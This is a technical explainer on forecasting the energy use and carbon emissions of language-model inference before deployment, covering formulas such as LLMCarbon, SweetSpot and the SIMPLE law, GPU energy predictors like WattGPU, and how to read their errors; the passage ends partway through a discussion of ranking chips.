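# Estimating the energy use and carbon footprint of generative AI before it is deployed

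## What an estimate made before deployment contains

Generative AI models produce text, images, video or computer code on request. They run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), in data centres, which also use electricity for cooling and power conversion. A service's energy use is the electricity it consumes. Its carbon footprint is the greenhouse gas that power stations release to supply that electricity, plus the emissions from making and disposing of the equipment. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) that all data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. It expects them to use 950 terawatt-hours by 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity demand.

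Anyone planning a new AI service has to choose a model, the chips to run it on, where to put them and how much capacity to provide. All of these choices affect emissions, and most are expensive to undo once the servers are installed. Yet carbon is often left out of the discussion at the design stage, according to *Breaking the ICE* (Sikand, Mehra and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the consultancy Accenture. Part of the reason is that, without a way to predict energy use, a planner has to run every candidate model on every candidate chip, a problem *WattGPU* (2026) describes. For the 42 language models and eight types of GPU in that study, this would mean testing up to 336 pairings and having access to all eight GPUs.

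### Prediction and measurement

Most of the well-known carbon tools for AI can give a figure only after a run has happened. CodeCarbon, a free software library, is the usual example. While a program runs, it measures the power draw of the processor, GPU and memory every 15 seconds by default, multiplies each reading by the length of the interval and adds up the results. It then multiplies the total by the local grid's emissions per unit of electricity, as CodeCarbon's *Methodology* explains. This works only on hardware the user controls. To estimate the impact of requests to models that a company hosts and sells access to, CodeCarbon's *Frequently Asked Questions* page recommends a different tool, EcoLogits.

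An older approach estimates energy use by multiplying a chip's rated power by its running time. Rated power, or TDP, is the maker's figure for the heat a chip is designed to give off under sustained load, and it is often used to approximate power draw. The method needs no sensors, but the running time normally comes from a finished run, so the result isn't usually a forecast. A planner can make a forecast by guessing the running time, and the estimate is then about as accurate as the guess.

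Measurements also contain errors, which matters because researchers judge predictions against them. Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, ran 50 image and language models on a single workstation and compared CodeCarbon and the rated-power method with a cheap energy meter at the wall socket. Both methods were off by up to 40%. CodeCarbon's estimates were always too low because it does not measure the power supply, the cooling or other parts of the machine. The rated-power method assumed a constant 300 watts, too much for the smallest models and far too little for the largest, which drew as much as 534 watts. Some of that gap comes from comparing a figure for one chip with a meter reading for the whole workstation. A forecast that perfectly matches a GPU's internal sensor likewise omits any energy use the sensor does not measure.

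### The basic formula

The usual calculation is a chain of multiplications with one addition at the end:

**emissions = requests × energy per request × PUE × carbon intensity + a share of embodied emissions**

A system that has not been deployed has no running time, so a planner builds the estimate up from a single request. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (Kim, Yoo and Chung, 2025), a review of the field, instead starts from a running system. It multiplies power by running time, power usage effectiveness (PUE) and carbon intensity, then divides by the number of requests.

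*Requests* is a count over some period, such as a year. The planner has to decide what counts as one request. A task handed to a coding agent, a program that calls a model many times to finish its work, might count as one request or as hundreds. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published estimates, gives a reference value of 150 watt-hours for one coding agent task and 0.34 watt-hours for a short chat answer.

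*Energy per request* is measured in joules or watt-hours. A joule is the energy that one watt of power delivers in one second, so a watt-hour is 3,600 joules and a kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing which equipment it covers. Google reports 0.24 watt-hours for a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant, or 0.10 if only the active AI chips are counted. Bahi found a roughly hundredfold spread among published estimates for one chatbot answer, and attributed most of it to differences in which equipment each study includes and what it treats as one unit of work. In the formula above, energy per request should cover the whole server, including its ordinary processors and memory, and a share of the energy used by machines kept idle in reserve.

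*PUE*, short for power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1 would mean that all the electricity went to computing equipment. Google reports an average of 1.09 across its data centres, and the median of the values Bahi collected is 1.13.

*Carbon intensity* is the emissions per kilowatt-hour of electricity, in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent (gCO2e/kWh). "Equivalent" means that other greenhouse gases are counted as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. The basic formula uses the average over all the electricity supplied in a place and period, but some decisions call for the marginal emission rate, which is the change in a grid's emissions when demand changes slightly. Carbon intensity varies by location, and the US figures that CodeCarbon uses range from 24 gCO2e/kWh in Vermont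 to 893 in West Virginia, with a national value of 350.

*Embodied emissions* come from making, transporting and disposing of the equipment, while *operational emissions* come from the electricity that runs it. A planner spreads the embodied emissions over the hardware's working life and assigns each service a share based on how long it uses the hardware. Embodied emissions are usually the smaller part. In *Exploring the sustainable scaling of AI dilemma*, Desroches, Chauvin and colleagues (2025) modelled a typical large company's AI use and estimated that embodied emissions made up about 5% of the resulting greenhouse gas emissions.

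Suppose a server uses 1,080 joules (an invented figure) to answer one request. Dividing by 3,600 converts this to 0.3 watt-hours, and multiplying by a PUE of 1.13 gives 0.339 watt-hours, or 0.000339 kilowatt-hours. At the US average of 350 gCO2e/kWh, the request causes about 0.12 grams of emissions, excluding any share of embodied emissions. A million such requests a day use 339 kilowatt-hours and emit about 119 kilograms. The same service would emit 8 kilograms a day in Vermont and 303 in West Virginia.

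Applying PUE twice overstates energy use. Bahi's 0.34 watt-hours already includes the building's overhead, so multiplying it by a PUE of 1.13 would inflate the answer by 13%. Similarly, once a user sets a PUE in CodeCarbon, every energy figure in the results file already includes it.

### What happens during a request

The energy a request uses depends on how much text goes in and comes out. Language models process text as tokens, which are often parts of words. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) splits inference, the running of a trained model to answer requests, into two phases. The model processes the whole input at once in the prefill phase, then generates the output one token at a time in the decode phase. To avoid recomputing everything at each step, the system stores its results for earlier tokens in a key-value (KV) cache and rereads them for every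 new token.

Decode usually uses more energy than prefill because the chip has to fetch the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, from memory again for each step, whereas in prefill one fetch serves many input tokens. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) reports tests in which prefill contributed almost nothing to energy use. Assuming that decode dominates is reasonable for short questions but not for long documents. Bahi's reference value rises from 0.34 watt-hours for a short chat answer to 2.9 for a chat over a document of about 10,000 tokens and 40 for an input of about 100,000 tokens, though the last figure rests on a single estimate.

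Batching means processing several requests together on the same chips. One fetch of the parameters then serves many users, which lowers the energy per request, so small tests are a poor guide to large services. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that some common estimates overstate the energy use of large deployments that handle many requests at once. A new service may have software that supports large batches but too little traffic to fill them, so a planner who uses a large provider's figure will probably underestimate the energy per request.

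Unlike a dense model, a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, but the chips still have to hold all of them in memory. The planner therefore needs the active parameter count to estimate the energy used for arithmetic and the total count to estimate the number of chips.

### How to read an error figure

Researchers who test a prediction method most often report its mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average size of the error as a percentage of the measured value. Sikand and colleagues predict energy from a model's size and the length of its input and output. Their method had a MAPE of 15.3% on 46 measurements. The calculation multiplies rated power by an assumed utilisation of 26% and treats requests one at a time, without batching.

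MAPE does not show whether a prediction is too high or too low. In the published examples, the prediction was about 16% too low for GPT-Neo 2.7B and about 14% too high for the larger Pythia 12B. Such errors partly cancel across a list of models, but if an organisation runs only one model, the same error applies to every request and does not cancel, however many requests there are.

Another common figure is R², which measures how closely a set of points follows a fitted line, with 1 being a perfect fit. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* reports an R² of 0.998 between energy and parameter count. The models all came from the Qwen2.5 family, had only 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and ran the same workload, so this result is weak evidence about a much larger model from another developer.

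### What the planner knows, forecasts and chooses

| Quantity | Unit | Position before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | number per day or year | Forecast |
| Input and output length | tokens per request | Forecast, though the planner can cap the output |
| Model | parameters, total and active | Choice; size is public for open models |
| Chips | watts of rated power | Choice; rated power is public, actual draw is a forecast |
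| Batch size | requests processed together | The planner sets the maximum, demand decides the rest |
| PUE | ratio | Known for an existing building, forecast for a new one |
| Carbon intensity | gCO2e/kWh | Past values known, future values forecast |
| Embodied emissions | kgCO2e | Depends on makers' disclosures and on how long the hardware stays in use |

The choices interact, since a location fixes both the PUE and the carbon intensity, and a larger model can require different chips. If the service is built on somebody else's hosted model, the planner doesn't control most of the inputs. Sikand and colleagues note that vendors rarely disclose the technical details of their models or the infrastructure behind them, so the planner has to estimate even the quantities that are supposed to be known.

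The forecasts also become outdated quickly. The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, so a measurement from last year would be far too high for the same task today. It also reports that video generation, reasoning and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than simple text. If users move towards those, an error in forecasting what they ask for could easily have a much larger effect than a 15% error in the energy of each answer.

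### Why inference gets most of the attention

When a planner deploys an existing model, its training has already happened, so the choice of chips, location and capacity changes only the emissions from inference, which grow with every request. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a model whose training emitted 50.5 tonnes of CO2e and which emits at least 0.368 grams per answer. At that rate, about 137 million answers would emit as much as the training did. A service with a million requests a day would reach that number in four and a half months.

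A full life-cycle account still includes development. In *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment*, Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026) divide the footprint of training and experiments by the number of requests the model will serve over its lifetime, then add the result to each request. This also requires a forecast of lifetime use, which an outside customer of a popular model can hardly make. Desroches and colleagues left out the original training of such models for a similar reason.

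Inference's share across the industry is unclear. The newsletter article *The IEA Weighs in* quotes the IEA as writing in 2026 that the balance of AI energy use had "already shifted decisively from training to inference". *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) cites an estimate that inference uses 80–90% of all AI computing power, and Kim and colleagues repeat a claim that the share for language models may exceed 90%. Older figures are lower. Google attributed 60% of its machine-learning energy use to inference in 2019–2021. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* gives a share of 65% for one Meta language model, while *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026) attributes about a third of Meta's overall machine-learning carbon footprint to inference.

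Recent evidence from individual companies doesn't fit the highest claims about inference's share either. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, finds in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 roughly evenly between inference and research and development. It also puts Anthropic's 2025 computing spending at $4.1 billion for development and $2.7 billion for inference, which makes inference about 40% of the total.

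Much of the disagreement probably arises from whether experiments count as training. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of OpenAI's spending on development computing in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. If the same proportion held in 2025, inference would be half of OpenAI's computing when experiments are counted as training, and about 91% when only the final runs are counted. These are shares of computing power or money, and shares of energy could differ somewhat.

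## Calculating a request's energy from the model's design

Developers of open models publish the models' dimensions, such as the number of layers and the width of each layer. A planner can use those numbers and the length of a request to count the arithmetic a chip has to do and the data it has to move, then convert both into joules without running the model. The method began with training runs, where counting arithmetic alone works well, but for inference the planner has to count the data moved too.

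### LLMCarbon and the trouble with training equations

*LLMCarbon* (Faiz, Kaneda and colleagues, 2023), an early forecasting tool, estimates emissions through a chain of calculations. It calculates the parameter count from the number and width of the layers, then the number of arithmetic operations from the parameters and tokens. It divides the operations by the number of chips and the speed each one reaches to get the running time, and multiplies that by power to get energy. Multiplying energy by PUE and carbon intensity gives emissions. The tool estimates embodied emissions separately, from the area of each chip and the fraction of its working life that the job takes up.

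Inference only runs the model forwards, which takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a multiplication and an addition). Training takes about six because it also involves calculating how to adjust the parameters.

Take GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI trained on 300 billion tokens. The rule gives about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. On 10,000 Nvidia V100 GPUs, each reaching 24.6 trillion operations a second, that takes 14.8 days. At 330 watts per GPU (including its share of the server), a PUE of 1.1 and 429 gCO2e/kWh, the emissions come to 554 tonnes, against a published figure of 552. Faiz and colleagues did the same for four other models:

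| Model | Developer | Published emissions (tCO2e) | LLMCarbon's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 552.1 | +0.32% |
| T5 | Google | 46.7 | −2.22% |
| GShard | Google | 4.3 | +3.8% |
| Switch | Google | 59.1 | +8.2% |
| XLM | Meta | 39 | −3.54% |

An older tool, mlco2, overestimated the same five runs by 69% to 132%, because it assumes every chip always works at peak speed and draws peak power.

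These numbers are impressive, but they aren't quite forecasts. The hardware and data centre details came from the same two publications as the emissions, and the speed that GPT-3's chips reached, 19.7% of their peak, was known only after the run. A well-arranged run on 1,500 GPUs can reach 47%, but a planner who assumed that figure for GPT-3 would have budgeted for less than half the GPU-hours it needed. The test mostly confirms that the arithmetic is right when the chips' efficiency is already known.

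LLMCarbon was tested on inference only once, with GPT-3 running on 16 A100 GPUs with a batch of 32 requests and 128 input tokens. It predicted 3.1 seconds, and the real system took 3. The 3.3% error given for emissions reflects only this error in time, because the PUE and carbon intensity were assumed.

In *LLMCO2*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024) later used LLMCarbon to predict inference energy for six families of models and found errors of 71% to 233%, with an average of 124.9%. Two of the researchers had also worked on LLMCarbon. They attribute the errors to counting only arithmetic. Chips work at a fairly steady fraction of their peak speed in training, but in inference that fraction is lower and varies a lot between requests, because the chip spends much of its time waiting for data.

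### Counting arithmetic and memory traffic

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of *L* layers that represents each token as a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is the model's width, or "hidden dimension". Each layer uses attention to compare the current token with the earlier ones, then a feed-forward network to process each token separately.

A model computes attention in several parallel "heads". In the original design, each head has its own keys and values, which are stored in the KV cache. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. The size of the cache therefore depends on *R*, the ratio of key-value heads to query heads. *R* is 1 in the original design and 1/4 in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096.

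Almost all the work in a transformer is matrix multiplication, so one counting rule covers it. Multiplying an *m* × *k* matrix by a *k* × *n* matrix takes 2*mkn* operations. It also moves *mk* + *kn* + *mn* numbers, because the chip reads both matrices and writes the result. Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, apply this rule to every step of a layer and get:

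- **weights:** 4*d*²(5 + *R*) operations per token in each layer
- **attention:** 4*d* operations per token in each layer, for every token in the context

The weights require two operations per parameter, which matches LLMCarbon's rule for inference. For requests of ordinary length, they require far more arithmetic than attention does. In Llama 3.1 8B, attention would need as much arithmetic as the weights only at a context of about 21,500 tokens.

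Prefill and decode require the same arithmetic per token, but the chip reads the weights once for the whole input in prefill and once for every token in decode. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, can do roughly 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second and read 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 8B has 16 gigabytes of weights, which the H100 takes at least 4.8 milliseconds to read.

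Prefilling 500 tokens requires 8 trillion operations, which take the chip about 8.1 milliseconds. This is longer than it takes to read the weights from memory, so computation limits the speed. During decode, the arithmetic for one token takes 0.016 milliseconds, but reading the weights takes about 300 times as long, so memory limits the speed and the arithmetic units are mostly idle. The chip draws considerable power even while waiting for data, so its energy use doesn't depend simply on the number of operations.

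The requests in a batch share each reading of the weights but not their KV caches, since each request has its own history. Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, put this into one line:

**bytes read per output token = weights ÷ batch size + cache bytes per token × context length**

For Llama 3.1 8B, the cache takes up about 131 kilobytes per token. Over a request with 500 tokens in and 500 out, the context averages about 750 tokens, so generating each new token requires reading about 98 megabytes of cache. With one user, that is tiny next to the 16 gigabytes of weights that must also be read. Batching lets requests share each reading of the weights, but every request still needs its own cache read. At about 160 requests per batch, the amounts of cache and weights read are equal, and in larger batches reading the cache uses more energy.

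Niu and colleagues predict energy from three quantities: weight bytes, cache bytes and the time taken per token. Their estimates were within 3.73% on runs held out of the fitting. But they measured the decode time, so a planner would need a separate forecast of speed before using the method. They also fitted the coefficients separately to each model and hardware set-up.

The cache is also the reason why the cost of an answer grows faster than its length. The first output token requires reading the cache for the whole input. The second requires reading the input plus one token, and so on. Adding up these steps gives approximately

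**cache reads = input × output + output² ÷ 2**

With 500 input tokens, doubling the output from 500 to 1,000 tokens raises the cache reads from 375,000 to 1,000,000, or 2.7 times.

### Linear, bilinear and quadratic formulas

A linear formula assigns a fixed amount of energy to each input token and another to each output token, just as commercial providers charge a fixed price for each. A bilinear formula adds a term for input length times output length, so it assigns more energy to each output token after a long input, but still the same amount to every output token within an answer. A quadratic formula also adds the squares of both lengths, so it accounts for the cache growing during the answer.

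Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues compared all three on the same measurements, fitting each formula separately to each of 13 models:

| Formula | Terms | Average error (MAPE) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | input, output | 38.2% |
| Bilinear | input, output, input × output | 20.5% |
| Quadratic | the same, plus input², output² and a constant | 1.8% |

The measurements and the quadratic formula come from *SweetSpot*, an earlier paper by much the same group (Pizzini Cavagna, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). The group ran the 13 models on an H100 with input and output lengths from 64 to 4,096 tokens. They derived the formula by counting operations and memory accesses, then fitted six coefficients to the data. Its average error was 1.79%. The quadratic formula was much more accurate than the bilinear one in both studies, but *SweetSpot* put the bilinear formula's error at 31.4%, well above the 20.5% in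 the table. The later study gave more weight to requests with a low energy per token, which probably explains the difference.

The error below 2% was measured on the data used for fitting, and the coefficients for one model are of little use for another. When the later study fitted a single set of SweetSpot coefficients to all 13 models, the error rose to 63%, and on models left out of the fit it was 69%. To get an error near 2% for a new model, someone has to measure that model first, over a range of lengths. That removes most of the reason for having a formula, though it is still useful for estimating energy use at lengths nobody tested.

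SweetSpot is named after the point at which energy per output token is lowest. Very short answers are inefficient because the energy used for prefill is spread over few tokens, and very long ones because the cache keeps growing. For a 64-token input, the 13 models were most efficient at outputs of 64 to 512 tokens. On average, the best combination of input and output lengths produced 33 times as many tokens per joule as the worst, which was a 4,096-token input with a 64-token output.

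That ratio compares different jobs. Summarising a long document in one paragraph has among the highest energy use per token, and writing a longer summary would lower that figure while using more energy in total. Energy per request is the number to use for planning total consumption.

### Energy per operation and per bit

Vartziotis and colleagues tried to estimate a request's energy from the chip's energy use instead of measuring each model. Their estimator assigns 0.52 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to each arithmetic operation on an H100 and 11.68 picojoules to each bit moved to or from memory, based on earlier laboratory measurements of the hardware. It calculates the number of operations and bits from the model's design, then applies three correction factors to the memory traffic.

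They compared the results with published measurements by Caravaca and colleagues for 500 tokens in and 500 out:

| Model size (billion parameters) | Estimated (Wh) | Measured (Wh) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0118 | 0.0093 | +27% |
| 24 | 0.0324 | 0.0263 | +23% |
| 70 | 0.1707 | 0.1792 | −5% |
| 72 | 0.1707 | 0.2333 | −27% |

The estimator's average error across the four models is about 20%. It gives the two largest models the same estimate, although their measured energy differs by 30%. The same measurements were also used to set the three correction factors. With several adjustable numbers and only four models to match, the result isn't strong evidence that the estimator would do as well on a fifth.

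The estimator assumes six operations per parameter per token, which is the figure for training. For inference it should assume two, as both LLMCarbon's rule and the count from the matrices show. Arithmetic accounts for about 25 of the 42 joules estimated for the 8-billion-parameter model. Changing only the six to two would lower the estimate to about 26 joules, making it 23% too low instead of 27% too high.

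The estimator may come as close as it does partly because its count is three times too high, which makes up for some of the energy it leaves out. The 0.52 picojoules covers only the arithmetic units, and a working chip uses power for much else.

The correction factors probably also include an unstated effect of batching. The evaluation assumes that the chip handles one request at a time, so it would have to read all 16 gigabytes of weights for each of the 500 output tokens. By the paper's own coefficient, that would take about 750 joules, but the measured total was 33 joules. The requests that Caravaca and colleagues measured must therefore have shared their weight readings in sizeable batches. Vartziotis and colleagues do advise refitting the factors for any other chip, software or batch size.

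### The SIMPLE law

The SIMPLE law, from November 2026, is the most useful of these formulas to a planner, because it needs no measurement of the model in question. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues took the full count of operations and memory accesses, dropped the terms that made little difference and grouped the rest. The model's width, depth and head ratio appear openly in the result, so one set of coefficients serves every model:

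**energy = θ₁*d*²*L* × input + θ₂*dLR* × (input × output + output² ÷ 2) + (θ₀ + θ₃*dL*) × output**

The first term is prefill. The second is the cost of reading the KV cache, and the third is a "next-token" cost that stays the same for every token of the answer. The four coefficients, which give the energy in joules, are:

| Coefficient | Value |
|---|---|
| θ₀ | −1.866 × 10⁻³ |
| θ₁ | 3.308 × 10⁻¹¹ |
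| θ₂ | 1.041 × 10⁻⁹ |
| θ₃ | 2.020 × 10⁻⁷ |

θ₀ is negative, and no part of a chip uses negative energy. The coefficients are the numbers that best fit the data, and it would be a mistake to read them as physical constants.

The data come from SweetSpot and cover 13 dense models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, each running on one H100, with 49 combinations of input and output length and 1,000 requests per combination. When fitted to all the data, the formula has an average error of 12.0%. The more relevant test for a planner is to fit the coefficients to 12 of the models and predict the energy use of the one left out. On this test, the average error was 13.3%. A formula with 25 coefficients did slightly worse, at 14.2%, and one that describes each model only by its parameter count had an error of 45%.

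The 13.3% error is probably a little too low. The researchers chose which terms to keep by looking at the same 13 models, and most of these models share a family with another in the set. OPT 2.7B and Granite 3B even have the same width, depth and head ratio, so leaving one out still keeps a model with those values in the fit. But the error rises only slightly, from 12.0% to 13.3%, and the formula does seem to work for models outside the fit within this range of sizes.

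It also explains why a smaller model can use more energy than a larger one. For 500 tokens in and 500 out, the formula gives 43 joules for OPT 2.7B, which has *R* = 1, and 34 for Llama 3.1 8B, which has three times as many parameters but shares each set of keys and values among four heads. SweetSpot's separately fitted coefficients give almost the same figures. In measurements averaged over all 49 combinations, Qwen2 1.5B, which uses grouped-query attention, produced 49 tokens per joule, while OPT 1.3B, which doesn't, produced 21. A planner who picks the model with the fewest parameters to save energy could easily pick the wrong one, particularly if the answers are long.

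Doubling the number of layers doubles the prefill energy, while doubling the width quadruples it, so wide models are least energy-efficient with long inputs and short answers.

### A worked example

For Llama 3.1 8B, *d* = 4,096, *L* = 32 and *R* = 1/4. With 500 tokens in and 500 out:

- **Prefill:** 3.308 × 10⁻¹¹ × 4,096² × 32 × 500 = 8.9 joules
- **KV cache:** 1.041 × 10⁻⁹ × 4,096 × 32 × ¼ × (250,000 + 125,000) = 12.8 joules
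- **Next-token cost:** (−0.001866 + 2.020 × 10⁻⁷ × 4,096 × 32) × 500 = 12.3 joules

The total is 34 joules, or about 0.009 watt-hours. The next table shows how the total changes with the lengths, and what the same model would use without grouped-query attention.

| Request | Prefill (J) | KV cache (J) | Next-token (J) | Total (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 in, 500 out | 8.9 | 12.8 | 12.3 | 34.0 |
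| 500 in, 2,000 out | 8.9 | 102.3 | 49.2 | 160.4 |
| 4,000 in, 500 out | 71.0 | 72.5 | 12.3 | 155.8 |
| 500 in, 500 out, *R* = 1 | 8.9 | 51.2 | 12.3 | 72.4 |

Generating four times as much output takes 4.7 times the energy. A long input also takes more energy, because the chip has to process it once and then reread the input's cache for every token of the answer.

SweetSpot's coefficients for this model give 33.2 joules. That agreement is weak evidence, because both formulas come from the same measurements, which included Llama 3.1 8B. Caravaca and colleagues measured 33 joules for an 8-billion-parameter model, which is stronger evidence because it comes from a separate study. Some of that match is probably luck, since the batch sizes and software may well have differed.

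### Where the formula stops working

SIMPLE's biggest restriction is that its measurements come from heavy batching, on a chip with 1,000 requests waiting and a limit of 1,024 per batch, and its formula doesn't include batch size. In SweetSpot, Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 1B, at its most efficient output length, produced 121 tokens per joule with the limit at 1,024 and 49 with the limit at 64. For Falcon-RW 7B, the best result fell from 18.8 tokens per joule with 1,000 requests to 2.3 with 10, while the result for the least efficient combination of input and output lengths hardly changed (0.50 against 0.42). Batching helps less when the input is long because a long input keeps the arithmetic units busy by itself.

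The 34-joule figure is therefore close to a best case. An internal service that answers one person at a time would have to read the weights again for every token, so it would use more than 20 times as much energy (the 750 joules calculated above).

The formula's 13% error on models of up to 9 billion parameters is not a reliable guide to its error on larger ones. For Llama 3.3 70B (*d* = 8,192, *L* = 80, *R* = 1/8), it gives 186 joules for 500 tokens in and 500 out. Vartziotis and colleagues quote a measurement of 645 joules for a model of that size, about three and a half times as much. Smaller batches and the hardware may each explain some of the gap. The model's 140 gigabytes of weights don't fit in the 80 gigabytes of memory on one H100, so the work has to be split among several chips, which use energy to exchange data and to wait for one another.

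SIMPLE will probably underestimate prefill energy for very long inputs, because it leaves out the term for input². The omission is harmless up to 4,096 tokens, the limit of the data, but beyond about 20,000 tokens, attention needs more arithmetic than the weights do. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues nevertheless apply the formula to reasoning models and coding agents, including inputs of 68,000 tokens.

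All the coefficients are for Nvidia's H100 chip running one program, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. The correction for another chip depends on the mix of prefill and decode. According to the values that Vartziotis and colleagues list, an arithmetic operation takes 35% more energy on the older A100 than on the H100, but moving a bit takes only 12% more. Software can matter more than the chip. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues cite measurements in which TensorRT-LLM and vLLM, another program designed for serving many users, used only about 5% of the GPU energy of a general-purpose library. The formula also assumes 16-bit weights and cache, but many operators compress both to 8 or 4 bits, which reduces the memory traffic.

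SIMPLE doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models and isn't easy to adapt to them. LLMCarbon estimates their arithmetic from a smaller dense model, treating Google's 1.5-trillion-parameter Switch as one with 7.4 billion. That may be accurate enough for training. In inference, different requests in a batch use different experts, so the chip may have to read many experts for each round of tokens, and each read serves fewer requests than in a dense model. A planner who enters only the active parameters will therefore underestimate the memory traffic.

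The 34 joules cover only the GPU. Google's figure for the total energy of a Gemini prompt is 2.4 times its figure for the active chips. At that ratio, the example request would use about 82 joules, including the building's overhead.

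## Predicting energy from measurements of other models and chips

The SIMPLE law of Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues would need new measurements for every other type of chip. A statistical predictor can avoid this. Researchers measure many pairs of model and chip, describe each pair by numbers anyone can look up, such as parameter count, number of layers and memory bandwidth, and train the predictor to estimate power, time or energy from these numbers. A planner can then enter the specifications of an unmeasured pair to get an estimate.

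Predicting energy from measurements of other models and chips works only to the extent that the new model-chip pair resembles the measured ones, so how researchers test a predictor matters as much as the error they report.

### Leaving out whole chips or models

The data usually contain many near-duplicates, because the same model runs on the same chip several times or with slightly different request lengths. If researchers set aside a random fifth of the measurements for testing, almost every test measurement has a near-duplicate in the training data. A predictor can then do well by reusing the energy value of the closest training measurement, but a planner considering a new chip has no measurement that close.

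Leave-one-out testing imitates the planner's position of predicting energy use without measurements of the chip or model. Researchers remove every measurement of one chip, train on the rest, predict the removed chip's energy use, and repeat this for each chip. They can do the same with models.

Caravaca, Cuevas and Cuevas (2025), in *From Prompts to Power*, took more than 32,500 measurements of 55 published models and 100 altered versions of them, on 21 GPU configurations. Their best predictor had an average error of 8.0% in ordinary cross-validation, which tests on random shares of the data, and 10.5% on Qwen2.5 14B, a model kept out of training. Between the same two tests, the error of another of their predictors rose from 9.5% to 17.1%. The 10.5% probably understates the error for an unfamiliar model family, since the measured models included several other sizes of Qwen2.5. The test held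 out one model and no chips, so it provides no evidence for the abstract's claim that the predictor is accurate on unseen hardware.

### WattGPU

The most thorough test on unseen chips so far is *WattGPU*, from July 2026. Its data come from Watt Counts, a public set of power and speed measurements for 50 language models on 10 Nvidia GPUs. *WattGPU* excludes two consumer GPUs and eight mixture-of-experts models, leaving 42 dense models (0.1 to 27 billion parameters) and eight data-centre GPUs (released between 2018 and 2024).

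The measurements cover batch work and live serving. In batch work, all the requests are waiting at the start and the GPU runs at full speed. In live serving, requests arrive at random, at average rates of 0.017 or 0.33, presumably per second. That would be about one a minute or one every three seconds, so even the higher rate is low for a public service.

WattGPU consists of two predictors, one for the GPU's average power draw and one for the time it takes per output token. All the inputs are public specifications or simple calculations from them, apart from the type of load:

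| | Power draw | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Clock speed, ratio of boosted to normal clock speed, transistor count, memory bandwidth, release year | Memory bandwidth, size and type, peak arithmetic speed, release year |
| Model | Type, parameter count, layers, key-value heads | The same, plus attention heads and width |
| Load | Batch or live | Batch or live |
| Calculated | Time to read the weights once | The same, plus time to do one token's arithmetic |

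Both predictors are sets of boosted decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a case, such as whether the memory bandwidth is above some value, and outputs a number. Boosting builds the trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. The power predictor has 100 trees, each up to six tests deep.

Decision trees can hardly predict a value outside the range of their training data, so the researchers divided each power reading by the GPU's rated power or its configured limit. This puts a 70-watt T4 and a 700-watt H200 on the same scale. The predictor can then handle a chip that draws more watts than any it was trained on, as long as the fraction is within the range of the training data.

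The next table gives the median errors. The simple formula for power multiplies rated power by an assumed load. The simple formula for time divides the time needed to read the weights from memory by the batch size.

| New to the predictor | Power, batch | Power, live | Time, batch | Time, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the pairing | 1.6% | 5.5% | 12.8% | 4.9% |
| The model | 2.0% | 6.7% | 15.6% | 5.6% |
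| The chip | 3.4% | 13.5% | 24.9% | 8.5% |
| *Simple formula* | 4.4% | 26.0% | 80.2% | 29.6% |

A new chip is harder to predict than a new model in every column. For batch work, WattGPU's 3.4% error is only slightly better than the 4.4% from assuming rated power, because a GPU at full load draws close to its rated power whichever model it runs. WattGPU is much more useful for live serving, where assuming full rated power gives a median error of 190%, meaning the typical estimate is nearly three times the true draw. Assuming 20% of rated power at low load and 60% at high load reduces the error to 26%, and WattGPU halves that. The researchers chose the two percentages to suit these same measurements, so a planner who had to guess them would probably do worse than 26%.

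These are medians, so half of the predictions are further off.

For batch work, multiplying power by time per token gives energy per token. Most of the error comes from the time estimate, so the energy estimate is likely to be off by around 25% on an unseen chip. The researchers suspect that published specifications can't capture how vLLM, the serving program in these tests, groups requests.

The same multiplication doesn't work for live serving, because the average power includes idle periods and the time per token doesn't. The planner should multiply power by hours instead. If the predictor gives 60 watts (an invented figure) for a GPU that is on all year, the forecast is 526 kilowatt-hours, and a 13.5% error is about 71 kilowatt-hours.

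### When a correct ranking is enough

Often the planner only needs to know which chip will use less energy. *WattGPU* uses Kendall's τ to measure how well its predictions rank the chips. This is the number of pairs of chips in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0.

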